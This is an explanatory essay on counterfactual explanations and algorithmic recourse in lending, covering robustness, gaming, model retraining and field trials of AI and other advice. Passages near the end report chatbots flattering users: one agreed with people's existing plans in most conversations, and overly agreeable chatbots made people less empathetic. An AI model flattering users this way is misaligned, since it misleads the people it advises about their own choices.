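Refused applicants are more likely to have low scores than high ones, so the pattern is mildly encouraging for them. But the texts gave a general instruction that suits almost anyone behind on their bills. They didn't identify which change would get a particular person a particular loan, so they are better evidence about reminders than about explanations.

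### A target on the credit card bill

Some American borrowers receive a personal target, although it is unrelated to a refusal. Under a 2009 law, credit card companies must state how much a customer would have to pay each month to clear her balance in three years. If our applicant's cards charged 20% interest, the figure for her $6,000 balance would be about $223 a month. This is more specific than anything on the FICO page, and it applies to the debt she needs to reduce.

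Homonoff and colleagues cite research by Agarwal and others (2014), who found that the requirement changed payments very little overall. Most of the change came from more customers paying exactly the stated amount. Printing a number on a bill can therefore influence what people do, but it isn't enough to make many of them follow it. Refused loan applicants might take such a figure more seriously because, unlike the cardholders, they could get a loan by reaching it.

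Other research that the same team cites suggests that personal information works better than general information. In a Mexican study of credit card disclosures, the only message that affected behaviour was a warning about the borrower's own low score. The most effective reminders to save mentioned the person's savings goal. A counterfactual explanation is personal in both ways, since it shows the applicant where she stands and concerns a loan she has asked for.

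The customers who paid exactly the stated amount also show how literally people can take a target. This is harmless for a card bill, because paying the stated amount for three years clears the balance if the customer adds no new debt. But an applicant who stops at exactly 25% utilisation has no margin if the lender has since raised its threshold.

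## Whether a completed change reverses the decision

The applicant to the invented lender has no margin, because the nearest input the lender would approve lies exactly on the threshold. If she cuts her card utilisation by 30 points instead of 35, her fraction completed is 0.86, but she scores −0.2 and the lender refuses her again. If the lender has raised its threshold by even a hundredth of a point, it will refuse her after the full 35-point cut.

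An applicant can be rejected again because she fell short of the suggested change or because the requirements have since changed. Other applicants may have caused the requirements to change by following the same advice.

### Missing the target slightly

*Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2022) defines the recourse invalidation rate as the probability that a recommendation fails to reverse the decision when a person carries it out slightly inexactly. If overshooting and undershooting are equally likely, a recommendation that would put the person right on a linear model's decision threshold has an invalidation rate of 50%.

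They tested existing methods on census, credit and criminal justice records. They scaled every input from 0 to 1, then added random errors to each recommendation, typically about 0.1 on every input. Wachter's method had an average invalidation rate between 43% and 50%, depending on the data and the model. In *Let Users Decide*, a summary for general readers, Pawelczyk (2022) says that small changes can invalidate recommendations as much as 60% of the time. That is close to the maximum of 61% in the paper's appendix, where the averages reach at most about 50%.

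These errors are not that small, since an error of 0.1 on card utilisation is 10 percentage points, or $1,000 of the applicant's debt. The simulation also added errors to inputs that nobody had been told to change. Real errors may be asymmetrical too. Someone who can see her balance can keep paying until it reaches the target, while someone who runs out of money will always fall short. The true failure rate could therefore be well above or below 50%.

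A lender can reduce the risk by recommending a change that goes past the threshold. For a linear model, Pawelczyk and colleagues worked out how far past it has to go. If only the applicant's utilisation is uncertain, their formula becomes

target score = 0.04 × σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − r)

Here r is the risk of failure she will accept, and σ is the standard deviation of her error in percentage points. Φ⁻¹(1 − r) is the point on a standard bell curve that a random draw exceeds with probability r. With a σ of 5 points, her options are:

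| Accepted risk of failure | Target score | Target utilisation | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 25.0% | $3,500 |
| 35% | 0.08 | 23.1% | $3,690 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 18.6% | $4,140 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 16.8% | $4,320 |

Cutting the risk from 50% to 10% costs her another $640. Whether that is worth it depends on how much she would lose from a second refusal, so Pawelczyk and colleagues let the user choose r. With the costs and benefits in the earlier example, she would need at least an 83% chance of approval to break even, so she could expect to lose by following a recommendation that only takes her to the threshold.

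For more complicated models, the paper's program, PROBE, approximates the model with a straight line near each candidate recommendation and penalises candidates whose estimated risk is above r. With r set at 35%, its average invalidation rates were 24% to 35%. By the paper's distance measure, its recommendations required changes 1.2 to 4.8 times as large as those from Wachter's method. Demanding near-certainty can require much larger changes. ROAR, an older method that guards against the worst case, cut the invalidation rate to zero for a linear model of the census data, but its recommendations required changes more than twice as large as PROBE's. For a neural network trained on credit records, ROAR found a working recommendation for only 6% of people.

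### When the model changes first

If the applicant repays $250 a month, the lender could replace its model during the 14 months that repayment takes. Rawal and colleagues showed in 2020 that recommendations can fail when a model is refitted to data from a later period or another place. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju responded in 2021 with ROAR, which looks for a change that would still work under the least favorable model within a set distance of the current one. Later researchers designed recommendations to stay valid over time, as in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024).

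A recommendation can fail even if the world doesn't change. Many different models can fit the same data almost equally well, and a counterfactual that works for one can fail for another. *ElliCE* (2026) addresses this problem with a method that looks for recommendations that work for all of these models.

Such protection has side effects. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi simulated applicants who followed one model's recommendations exactly, then replaced the model. Across 39 datasets, the recommendations that most often still led to approval generally moved applicants toward profiles where approved people clearly outnumbered refused ones. Those profiles tend to reflect the circumstances of the majority, so making recommendations safer mostly widened the gap between demographic groups in how much they had to change. Some methods kept recommending larger changes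 after the success rate had already reached its maximum.

Ganesh and colleagues object to putting the whole burden on applicants, because the lender chooses the new model. Suppose a randomly chosen replacement would honour the applicant's recommendation with probability p. If the lender trains k replacements independently, the probability that at least one would honour it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.5, three candidate models raise her chance from 50% to 87.5%. But the formula covers one applicant at a time, and a lender uses the same model for everybody. A model that approves her may reject someone else who made the recommended change. The researchers therefore also tested picking the single model under which the most recommended changes led to approval. Choosing among ten models raised the success rate, and choosing among 100 raised it further, mostly in cases where it had started out middling.

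The lender could instead promise by contract to honour its recommendation, as Wachter and colleagues suggested. That requires no search, but the lender would sometimes have to lend to people whom its new model rates as poor risks. Neither arrangement helps an applicant who goes to a different lender, but a recommendation with a wide margin might.

#### Competing for a fixed number of places

Some institutions can't approve everyone who meets the previous cut-off. When the number of places is fixed, as in the simulation by Ceccon and colleagues, the cut-off depends on who applies. In their illustration, two of four applicants get in, with a cut-off of 0.51. The other two raise their scores to about 0.51 and reapply, but two new applicants also apply, one of them with a higher score. One of the returning applicants is rejected again, even though she did what the institution told her to do.

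When the institution recommended reaching the most recent cut-off, recourse reliability was about 0.4, meaning that about 60% of the people who came back with the change fully made were turned away. Ceccon and colleagues regard 0.8 as high reliability. Their method learns from repeated simulation what score to recommend and which changes reach it most easily. It can exceed 0.8, but only if people do more. When they held reliability at about 0.95 and extended the period of validity from one round to five, a smaller share of refused applicants returned with the change made. Adding a fixed safety margin to the cut-off also improved reliability, but fewer people completed the change than with a learned target of the same reliability.

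The loan applicant would face the same choice. A target that will still be valid in 14 months is more useful to her than one that may expire in three, but harder to reach. The figures may not apply to her, because Ceccon and colleagues based some of their rules for giving up and reapplying on a study of medical school applicants. Competition is also a bigger problem for universities and employers than for a lender that has money for everyone above its threshold. *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (2026) combines this kind of scarcity with the feedback that occurs when people's responses to a model change the data it learns from.

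### Gaming and improvement

Lenders refit their models on records of who repaid, so whether a recommended change still reverses the decision after a refit depends partly on how the change affects repayment.

Suppose the applicant borrows $3,500 from a company that doesn't report to credit bureaus and uses it to pay down her cards. Her utilisation falls to 25% and she scores 0, but she still owes $6,000 in total, possibly at a higher interest rate. This is gaming, because it doesn't improve her ability to repay. Paying the $3,500 out of her earnings would be improvement, provided it left her better able to repay the new loan. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of gaming: opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score.

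Gaming in this sense doesn't require dishonesty. The applicant may think that moving her debt is a sensible way to follow the lender's advice. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, avoid the word "gaming" because people can follow a recommendation in good faith without changing the quality that the model predicts.

A person can change a model's prediction without changing the condition it predicts. If a model diagnoses Covid from symptoms, a patient can change the diagnosis by taking cough drops without affecting the infection, because the cough is an effect of the disease. To change the condition itself, a person has to act on one of its causes. Causes are harder to identify in credit data, because high card balances can cause missed payments but can also be a sign that someone is already in financial trouble. Credit utilisation may therefore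 be both a cause and an effect.

Three methods of choosing a recommendation handle this differently. In the table, D = 1 means that the lender approves the applicant, and Y = 1 means that she would repay. Xₐ and Yₐ are her inputs and repayment after she takes action a, and do(a) means that she takes the action and its effects follow. The lender chooses t, the minimum probability of success.

| Method | Finds the lowest-cost | Such that |
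|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | new inputs x′ | D(x′) = 1 |
| Causal recourse | action a | P(D(Xₐ) = 1 given x, do(a)) ≥ t |
| Improvement-focused causal recourse | action a | P(Yₐ = 1 given x, do(a)) ≥ t |

Causal recourse accounts for an action's knock-on effects, but like a counterfactual explanation, it requires only that the action lead to approval, so the unreported loan would qualify under both. Under the improvement-focused method, the loan would qualify only if it made her likely enough to repay. If the lender's model is accurate, an action that makes her likely to repay should usually get her approved too.

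In simulations in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022), almost nobody who followed the other two methods improved when gaming was easy. Where every input was a cause of the outcome, causal recourse also led to improvement, because there was nothing to game. The improvement-focused actions took more effort. To use the improvement-focused method, a lender must also know what causes repayment as well as what predicts it.

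### When the advice changes the model

Suppose that in an ordinary year, 500 people with a credit utilisation of 25% get loans from a lender, and 80% of them repay. The lender wants a repayment rate of at least 75%. One year, another 200 people reach 25% by moving debt to unreported loans, and only 60% of them repay. The repayment rate for the whole group is now (400 + 120) ÷ 700, or about 74%. When the lender refits its model, it stops approving people at 25%. It will then refuse applicants who were still working towards that target, as well as new applicants who reached it by always keeping their balances low.

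If the 200 had repaid their cards out of earnings and become as reliable as the original 500, the rate would have stayed at 80% and the advice would have remained valid. It would also have remained valid if only 150 people had moved their debts, because the rate would then have been 75.4%. So gaming may keep working as long as few people do it.

König, Fokkema and colleagues turned this problem into a definition in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. They imagine a lender that retrains on a mixture of two kinds of data:

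α × (data from before the advice) + (1 − α) × (data from refused applicants who followed it)

A recourse method is performatively valid for a group of people if

D_new(x) ≥ D_old(x), for every x in the group and every α from 0 to 1

Since D is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, this means the best possible retrained model never refuses anyone in the group whom the old model would have approved. The condition must hold for every α because nobody knows in advance how many people will follow the advice.

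The advice is safe if knowing what an applicant did after her refusal wouldn't help the lender predict her repayment once it has her current inputs. In the unreported-loan example, it would help. A person who has always been at 25% is a better risk than one who has just reached it by moving her debts, but the model receives the same inputs for both, so retraining lowers both their scores.

König and colleagues then proved that, if no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once, performative validity can fail in only two cases. Either the recommended action changes an effect of the predicted quality, or the original decision or the recommendation depended on such an effect.

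#### A master's degree or a busier GitHub account

The paper's main example is a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for a software engineering job. In past data, good candidates usually had either a master's degree in the subject or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The company could advise a rejected applicant to get the degree or to post code more regularly. The degree teaches her software engineering, so it will probably still help her under a future model. GitHub activity is a result of being a keen programmer, but anyone can fake it with a tool that posts changes automatically every day. If many applicants do this, the retrained model will give GitHub activity little weight, and the advice will not help later applicants who followed it.

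Even the advice to get a degree can fail. In a second version of the example, an unseen trait called autonomy is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without a degree, only the qualified ones are. The company interviews anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified.

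Degree holders have a 55% chance of being qualified, so the company interviews them. It rejects people with neither a degree nor any activity and advises them to get the degree. These people all have an autonomy of 0.55 or less, and those who get the degree become qualified only if their autonomy is between 0.45 and 0.55, which is true of 0.10 ÷ 0.55, or 18%, of them. If they make up a fifth of degree holders in the new data, degree holders' overall chance of being qualified falls to 0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 55%, or about 48%. The company then rejects everyone with a degree.

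The advice was honest and did turn some people into qualified engineers. It failed because the company had used GitHub activity to decide whom to reject, so the people it told to get degrees were the less autonomous ones. Taking GitHub activity out of the model would prevent this but might make the model much less accurate. König and colleagues also found conditions under which advice to change only causes stays valid anyway. One is that the hidden influences take new random values before the person reapplies, as the day's weather would. Another holds for many simple causal relationships, including linear ones with added noise.

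#### Results after retraining

König and colleagues compared the three methods in simulations using five kinds of synthetic data and one college admissions setting, in which a model predicts students' first-year grades. They assumed that rejected applicants followed the advice they were given, then retrained the model on data in which a third of the cases came from people who had done so. In the admissions setting, the acceptance rate of people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse fell by nearly 80%. With improvement-focused recourse, acceptance rates did not change in any setting.

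The contrast is so stark partly because of how the researchers designed the settings. Each had one cause and one effect, and the effect was easier to change, so both approval-focused methods always recommended changing it. The result is good evidence that advice to change an effect can stop working because people follow it, but it can't show how often a real lender would recommend such changes. For credit utilisation, which may be both a cause and an effect, the outcome would depend on how people lowered it.

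### What happens to accuracy

Fokkema and colleagues studied the same process from the institution's side and proved that if a model already makes as few errors as possible, with both kinds of error counted equally, following its recommendations leads to more errors. This is because counterfactual explanations move people from where the model's predictions are fairly certain to its threshold, where they are usually least certain. Errors increase even if the change is a complete improvement, meaning that each person becomes as likely to repay as others who already had the new inputs.

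In their worked example, good and bad risks are equally common and the model gets about 12% of cases wrong. Every refused applicant then moves to the threshold, where half of people are good risks. If the change is real, the error rate is 50% among the newly approved and stays at 12% among those approved from the start, so the overall error rate rises to about 31%. If the refused applicants have all gamed the model instead, the overall error rate rises to 50%.

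A higher error rate doesn't necessarily lose the lender money. If the lender makes as much on a good loan as it loses on a bad one, lending to people on the threshold earns nothing on average, the same as refusing them. When the change is real, the share of good risks in this group has also risen from 12% to 50%, which one might reasonably call a success. The harm falls mainly on the half who borrow and then can't repay. With gaming, about 88% of the newly approved would default, and the lender would lose money as well.

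In tests on census and credit data, error rates rose in most cases. With Wachter's method, the rate for one model of the census data went from 21% to 30%. Error rates fell in a few other cases, including one from 15% to 5%. On a third dataset they also seemed to fall for some models, but the estimates were too noisy to be sure. The researchers used a separate model to estimate what would have happened to people who changed their inputs, because the true outcomes were unknown.

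*Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (Altmeyer, Giovan and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier simulation in which people followed recommendations and the model was repeatedly refitted. The threshold drifted towards the refused group, so approval became easier. A bank in that position would lend to more people, and more of them would default. A university that noticed more of its students failing might stop giving advice, and future applicants would be worse off.

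This is the opposite of the stricter threshold in the GitHub example, probably because of the data used for retraining. Altmeyer and colleagues treated people who had crossed the threshold as members of the successful group, while König and colleagues used their true qualifications. A lender that retrains before the defaults occur might therefore become more lenient at first and stricter later.

All of these findings about retraining and accuracy come from simulations in which the researchers chose how many people would act and how. They often had every refused applicant follow the advice exactly, whereas the field experiments found much smaller responses. In Fokkema and colleagues' tests, the error rate rose in proportion to the share of people who followed the advice. If one in ten refused applicants followed it in the worked example, the error rate would rise from about 12% to 14%, rather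 than to the 31% reached when all of them do. The advice probably poses little risk to a lender that sends a few letters a week, but it might be a problem for a score app that tells millions of users to make the same easy change.

#### Lenders that plan ahead

A lender that expects people to follow its advice can raise its threshold in advance. Suppose the invented lender expects refused applicants to cut their utilisation by up to 20 points whenever that would be enough for a loan. A cut of 20 points adds 0.8 to a score, so the lender raises its threshold from 0 to 0.8. The same people get loans as before, but those who start with scores between 0 and 0.8 now have to cut their utilisation first. Our applicant, who started at −1.4, needs a cut of 55 points instead of 35.

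Fokkema and colleagues showed that if people respond by gaming, the error rate returns to what it would have been without any advice, and all the effort is wasted. If people really improve, the lender ends up with the same customers but safer loans. Fokkema (2023) summarizes the work in *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification* and notes that the lender's best response makes the process of getting a loan harder for applicants. He still sees a use for counterfactual explanations where nobody has to act on them.

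Avasarala and colleagues looked for a model that would stay the same when retrained on people's responses to it. They simulated those responses, retrained the model on the results, and repeated the process. On credit card records from Taiwan, the model settled within a few rounds, however strongly people responded. On partly invented loan data, full retraining never settled when people responded strongly, although smaller adjustments at each round brought the model steadily closer to settling. The stable models did better than one trained as if nobody would respond, and their advantage grew as responses became stronger. The mathematical guarantee covers only responses more than a billion times weaker than the strongest they simulated, so a lender couldn't rely on it to promise an applicant that 25% will still be enough when she comes back.

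## Whether following model-generated advice leaves people better off

A lender that keeps its approval threshold fixed and approves everyone who reaches it may still leave some of those people worse off. Following a recommendation can change the lender's decision, the quality its model predicts, and the applicant's welfare, and a gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in the others.

Suppose the invented lender's applicant is considering cutting her card utilisation from 60% to 25%. As in the earlier example, the loan is worth $600 to her, and the change saves her $300 in interest but costs her $800 in money and effort.

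| What happens (hypothetical) | Lender's decision | Ability to repay | Her welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| She repays $3,500 out of earnings and the threshold stays the same | Approval | Better | $100 better off |
| She does the same, but the lender has raised its threshold | Refusal | Better | $500 worse off |
| She moves $3,500 of debt to a company that doesn't report it | Approval | No better | Better off if she keeps up the new loan, worse off if she defaults |
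| She ignores the letter | Refusal stands | Unchanged | Unchanged |

In the second row, she has become a better risk but lost $500, so she would have been better off ignoring the letter. This case is awkward for anyone who judges advice by whether it leads to improvement. In the third row, moving the debt is gaming.

Each outcome needs its own evidence. A lender knows its own decisions but sees repayment only from people it lends to. A credit score is a weaker substitute for repayment data because it is itself a model's prediction. To measure welfare, researchers have to ask people how they are or track something those people care about, such as income or health. None of the trials below measured all three outcomes, and none gave people counterfactual explanations. They tested chatbot advice, a counselling app and a standard recommendation for building credit.

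### How many people follow a chatbot's advice

In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a trial with 2,302 adults broadly representative of the British population. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions about it. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later and said whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

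Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies.

The control group's rate is surprisingly high for people who hadn't asked for help with anything. Part of the reason is that the hobby chatbot gave advice as well, at a rate of about four suggestions for every ten exchanges. Trying a new game or recipe is easy to do within a fortnight, and just as easy to claim. If every report was accurate, the true rate among people who discussed a problem was 75.6%. At the other extreme, suppose that nobody in the control group had really followed anything, and that people in the advice group who had done nothing were equally likely to say otherwise. The true rate r would then satisfy

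r + (1 − r) × 0.595 = 0.756

which gives an r of about 40%.

Neither figure measures excess uptake, and the 16-point gap between the groups doesn't either. The control participants reported on different advice, so the gap partly reflects how hobby tips differ from career or health advice.

Luettgau and colleagues also varied the chatbot's instructions. Giving it the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers raised the rate at which people reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 8 percentage points for the increase. Telling it to give specific, actionable advice made no detectable difference, but this is only weak evidence against adding named actions to explanations, because the instruction barely increased the amount of advice in the conversations. People were also more likely to report following advice that had surprised them. This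 may matter for credit, where most borrowers already know they should pay on time.

More than 60% of people said they had followed the chatbot's advice, even when their problem was severe or the advice had large consequences. The researchers worry that people don't rely on a chatbot any less when more is at stake. They may be right, but people could have counted a small first step as following the advice. Someone told to change careers, for example, could have answered yes after updating her CV.

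A counterfactual explanation sets a target, and a first step towards it may not be enough. The chatbot's users had no threshold to reach, and no decision depended on what they did, so the trial provides no evidence about validity. They could also object to a suggestion and get another, which probably made it easier to find something they were willing to do.

#### Personal details can put people off

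The small benefit from personal information may not be reliable. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version had no information about the user, another had her answers to an earlier survey, and a third had summaries of her previous conversations. After the first day, people with either personalised version reported following its advice less than people with the plain one, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Reported uptake rose over the week in all three groups, and the survey group closed much of its gap with the plain group.

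Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a chatbot intrusive if it already seems to know them. But the memory version had nothing to remember on the first day, so the problem may have been its instructions on how to personalise. The two results don't strictly conflict, because these participants answered straight after each conversation, whereas Luettgau's participants reported on the following weeks. A lender's letter might still make an applicant uneasy if it drew on everything the lender knew about her.

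#### Advice that agrees with the person

People can also report following advice that changed nothing because it recommended what they already had in mind. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) recorded a decision about real money instead of relying on self-reports. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize would go to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

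Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The interval for the difference between AI advice and no advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more, so a modest effect remains possible. Participants nevertheless rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 of a standard deviation on both ratings.

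The conversations help explain why advice that people admired had so little effect. The AI endorsed what the person was already planning in 87% of its conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. It named a sum to donate in 64% of its conversations, and these sums averaged £36.70, well above what people in the AI group went on to give.

If Maier and colleagues had only asked people whether they followed the advice, many could truthfully have said yes. The same could be true of some of the 75.6%. Counterfactual explanations don't have this weakness, because a refused applicant always learns that something would have had to be different.

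### Well-being after the conversation

To test whether advice helped, Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, on subjects such as mood, anxiety, sleep and social life, into one well-being scale. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had lost 0.09 points relative to people who had chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, they were 0.02 points below the hobby group, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. People whose chatbot had their personal details ended up 0.05 points above those whose chatbot didn't, but no better off than the hobby group.

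Participants who said they had followed the advice improved by 0.11 points more at the follow-up than those who said they hadn't. The same comparison for tips about hobbies showed a larger difference, 0.17 points, so the advice itself is not the most likely explanation. It is more likely that people who were ready to make changes, or already feeling better, were more inclined to act on any suggestion. Some may also have given positive answers to every question.

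Bad advice doesn't seem to explain the lack of benefit. A filter flagged and replaced harmful replies before participants saw them, and on later review only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. In each conversation group, about 6–8% of people showed clear signs of worsening depression or anxiety.

The trial leaves open whether AI advice helps. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Three weeks is also too short for most career advice to produce results, and a measure of general well-being can miss the benefit of a specific change. Someone who gets her shoulder treated may be very glad she did without scoring higher on a scale that also covers her sleep and her job.

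Repeated use may help more than a single conversation. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a multi-institution randomised trial of an app that encouraged students to take real-world actions, such as expressing gratitude to someone. Students used the app about three and a half days a week, more than the trial required, and it improved some of their positive moods. The researchers suspect that the focus on action contributed to the benefits, but the app also differs from a 20-minute chat in many other ways, including how often people use it.

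Asking people whether they liked the advice would be a poor way to measure whether it left them better off. In research published in *Science* and summarised by Stanford (2026), people who consulted overly agreeable chatbots about personal conflicts became more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, but still preferred those chatbots.

### Average effects that hide harm

Credit records and profits are easier to measure than well-being. Two trials that used them found average effects close to zero, but in both, some people seem to have gained and others lost.

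#### A loan to build credit

People whose credit scores suffer from a thin credit history are often advised to take a credit-builder loan. The lender puts the money in a locked account and releases it as the borrower makes payments. Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022), in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, studied a version offered by a credit union in St. Louis. Borrowers made 12 monthly payments of about $54 and got $50 back after each one, so they paid about $48 over the year for a savings plan that credit bureaus record as an ordinary loan.

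The researchers recruited 1,531 members who were interested in the loan. They encouraged everyone to take it, but told a randomly chosen half that they first had to complete about 50 minutes of online financial education. Staff didn't enforce this requirement, and only six people started the course, but the requirement still put many off. Within 18 months, 30% of the people who could sign up straight away had taken the loan, compared with 12% of the others.

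Offering easier access to the loan changed credit scores by an average of −1.9 points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to +3. Burke and colleagues call this a precise zero, which is fair for the effect of the offer. The estimate for the loan itself is much less precise, because the offer led only 18 in every 100 people to take one. Dividing by 0.18 gives an interval from roughly −40 to +19 points for those who took a loan because of the offer.

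The average also combined opposite effects. Six months after the offer, scores had risen by about 15 points among the third of people with the least instalment borrowing at the start, and fallen by about 17 among the third with the most. The heavier borrowers also fell behind on payments more often, probably mostly on their other loans. Many of them seem to have been unable to manage a small extra commitment.

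The direction of this split is more believable than its size. To explain the whole effect, the extra loans would have had to move scores by 80 or 90 points in each direction, which seems too much. The researchers found the split by using a machine-learning method to search many characteristics, although they also had reasons to expect it and corrected for the number of comparisons. By 18 months they could no longer detect the split.

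A counterfactual explanation could fail in the same way. A search might find that an applicant would qualify with one more loan in good standing if her record of late payments stayed the same. In St. Louis, however, loans and late payments changed together for the people who already owed the most.

Judging the advice by the people who took it would again have been misleading. In the group with easier access, the credit scores of people who took the loan rose 11 points relative to the scores of those who declined it. Since the offer had no average effect, Burke and colleagues conclude that people whose credit was already improving were more likely to sign up.

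#### A business adviser on WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split among 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an assistant built on GPT-4 any business question. The others received a standard training guide, which hardly anyone seems to have used. The researchers surveyed both groups on revenue and profit four times over the next two months.

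The assistant's average effect on performance was 0.05 of a standard deviation, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant lowered performance by nearly 10% for owners whose businesses started below the median in performance. It may have raised performance by more than 15% for the stronger half.

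Otis and colleagues planned this comparison before the trial, so the result is less likely to be a fluke than if they had found the split afterwards. The evidence is stronger for the loss among weaker businesses than for the gain among stronger ones, where the interval just includes zero. Owners reported their own figures, but it is hard to see why having an assistant would make struggling owners exaggerate their losses.

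In this trial, following the assistant's advice probably did harm. If the researchers had measured only whether businesses followed the advice, the weaker ones would have appeared satisfied with it.

### Choosing among suggestions

Weak and strong businesses got similar advice. Owners received an average of about two dozen suggestions, and the two groups asked similar questions. Otis and colleagues trained a model to predict an owner's group from her questions, and it did no better than chance.

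Owners of weaker and stronger businesses used the advice differently. Among weaker businesses without the assistant, 39% of owners mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes. Access to the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Discounts and advertising cost money and pay off only if they bring in enough new customers. Owners of stronger businesses were more likely to describe changes specific to their business, such as stocking a new detergent at a car wash or renting out gaming accessories at an internet café.

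The researchers analysed owners' descriptions to explain a result they already had, so this analysis can't prove that the discounts caused the losses. In their article for managers, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), they attribute the difference to judgement. Weaker owners may also have been less able to absorb a mistake, since a price cut that a busy shop can sustain for a month could wipe out a quiet shop's profit.

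#### A ranking made for one person

In *Can personalized digital counseling improve consumer search for modern contraceptive methods?*, Athey, Bergstrom and colleagues (2023) developed a tablet app for nurses at a women's hospital in Yaoundé, Cameroon, and tested it in a counselling trial. The nurse asked each client about her plans for children, her medical history and how much she minded side effects, and the app ranked the available contraceptive methods by how well they suited her.

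The trial randomly split the clients who had not already settled on a method into two halves. For one half, the app displayed the top-ranked method and the nurse suggested discussing it first, then moved on to the next if the client wasn't interested or wanted to hear more. For the other half, the app hid its ranking and listed the methods in random order, and the nurse asked the client which she wanted to discuss. Because everyone had answered the same questions beforehand, the trial isolates the effect of revealing the ranking.

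The researchers also varied the price of long-acting methods, which here meant an implant or a copper intrauterine device (IUD).

| Share adopting a long-acting method | Full price | Discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Random list | 11% | 28% |
| Tailored ranking | 35% | about 34% |

At full price, the tailored ranking tripled adoption, raising it about as much as a discount did. Most of the increase came from women who would otherwise have left without any method. Use of the pill or the injection did not fall by a matching amount.

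The headline figures are based on few people. About 400 women took part in the comparison of counselling styles, but only one in five were offered the full price, or about 40 in each counselling group. The true increase at full price could plausibly be from about 6 to 42 percentage points. Among the much larger group offered a discount, the ranking added only about 5 points.

A woman might agree to an implant out of deference to a nurse, so adoption alone doesn't show that she is better off. The other evidence is fairly reassuring. Women in later surveys, only some of whom had been in the trial, were equally satisfied with both styles of counselling. More women came back to start a long-acting method than gave one up. Athey and colleagues did not count pregnancies, but they infer that the ranking reduced unintended ones, because about 9% of women who rely on the pill become pregnant in the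 first year, compared with under 1% for the implant and the IUD.

#### Why the ranking worked better than the assistant

Both trials gave people advice that depended on what they had said. The Kenyan assistant had no fixed set of questions, and its users had to work out which suggestions suited them. The Cameroonian app began with fixed questions to collect the relevant information about the client, then presented one option at a time, with a trained nurse in the room.

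A counterfactual explanation shares one of the app's advantages because it names one or a few changes. The methods described earlier that let an applicant rule out or rank inputs are closer to what happened in Yaoundé.

Women who saw the ranking also discussed more methods in depth, and more of them ended up with a long-acting method that the app had ranked second or lower. So the benefit didn't depend on everyone accepting the first recommendation. A refusal letter with a single target gives an applicant no alternative, but a lender could similarly offer her another route when she says she can't take the first, as some of the interactive tools described earlier do.

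One newer trial of business advice gives the adviser a narrower job, and another adds information about the firm's position. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial in Kampala of a language model designed to help entrepreneurs understand their customers and increase demand. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera, 2026) describes a trial that gives informal firms digital tools and messages comparing them with others in their industry, partly to correct overconfidence. The trial's final survey is due in 2027. If weak businesses do badly because they can't tell which advice fits, both designs should hurt them less than an assistant that answers any question.

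### How much effort the advice demands

An implant or IUD also works for years with little effort from the user after the first visit, and clients in the trial could have it removed free of charge. A credit-builder loan requires a payment every month for a year, and about 40% of the St. Louis borrowers were more than 30 days late with at least one. Each late payment can stay on a credit report for seven years, so someone who takes out the loan and then pays late can end up worse off than if she had never taken it.

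Many of these borrowers had no money to spare. When the trial began, 64% of the borrowers in Burke and colleagues' sample had less than one $54 payment in their accounts at the credit union. Those with credit cards or similar accounts were, on average, over their limits. The invented lender's applicant would need $250 a month for 14 months, which is more than four times the payment in the trial, for slightly longer. If she had to pay other bills late to find the money, following the advice would damage the credit record it is supposed to improve.

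Chatbots recommend building savings, which would protect someone with $50 in her account. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) simulates people who follow a language model's financial advice and finds that they build larger savings buffers and invest more in diversified shares, as economic theory recommends. But the simulated people act on the advice in every period of their lives, so the study measures how sound the advice is and does not show whether she could carry it out.

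Burke and colleagues found some evidence that the credit-builder loan increased savings at the credit union, which would benefit even borrowers whose scores didn't change. They also suggest that providers could avoid the worst results by checking for existing instalment debt before offering the loan. Similarly, a lender could check an applicant's other monthly payments before recommending a repayment.
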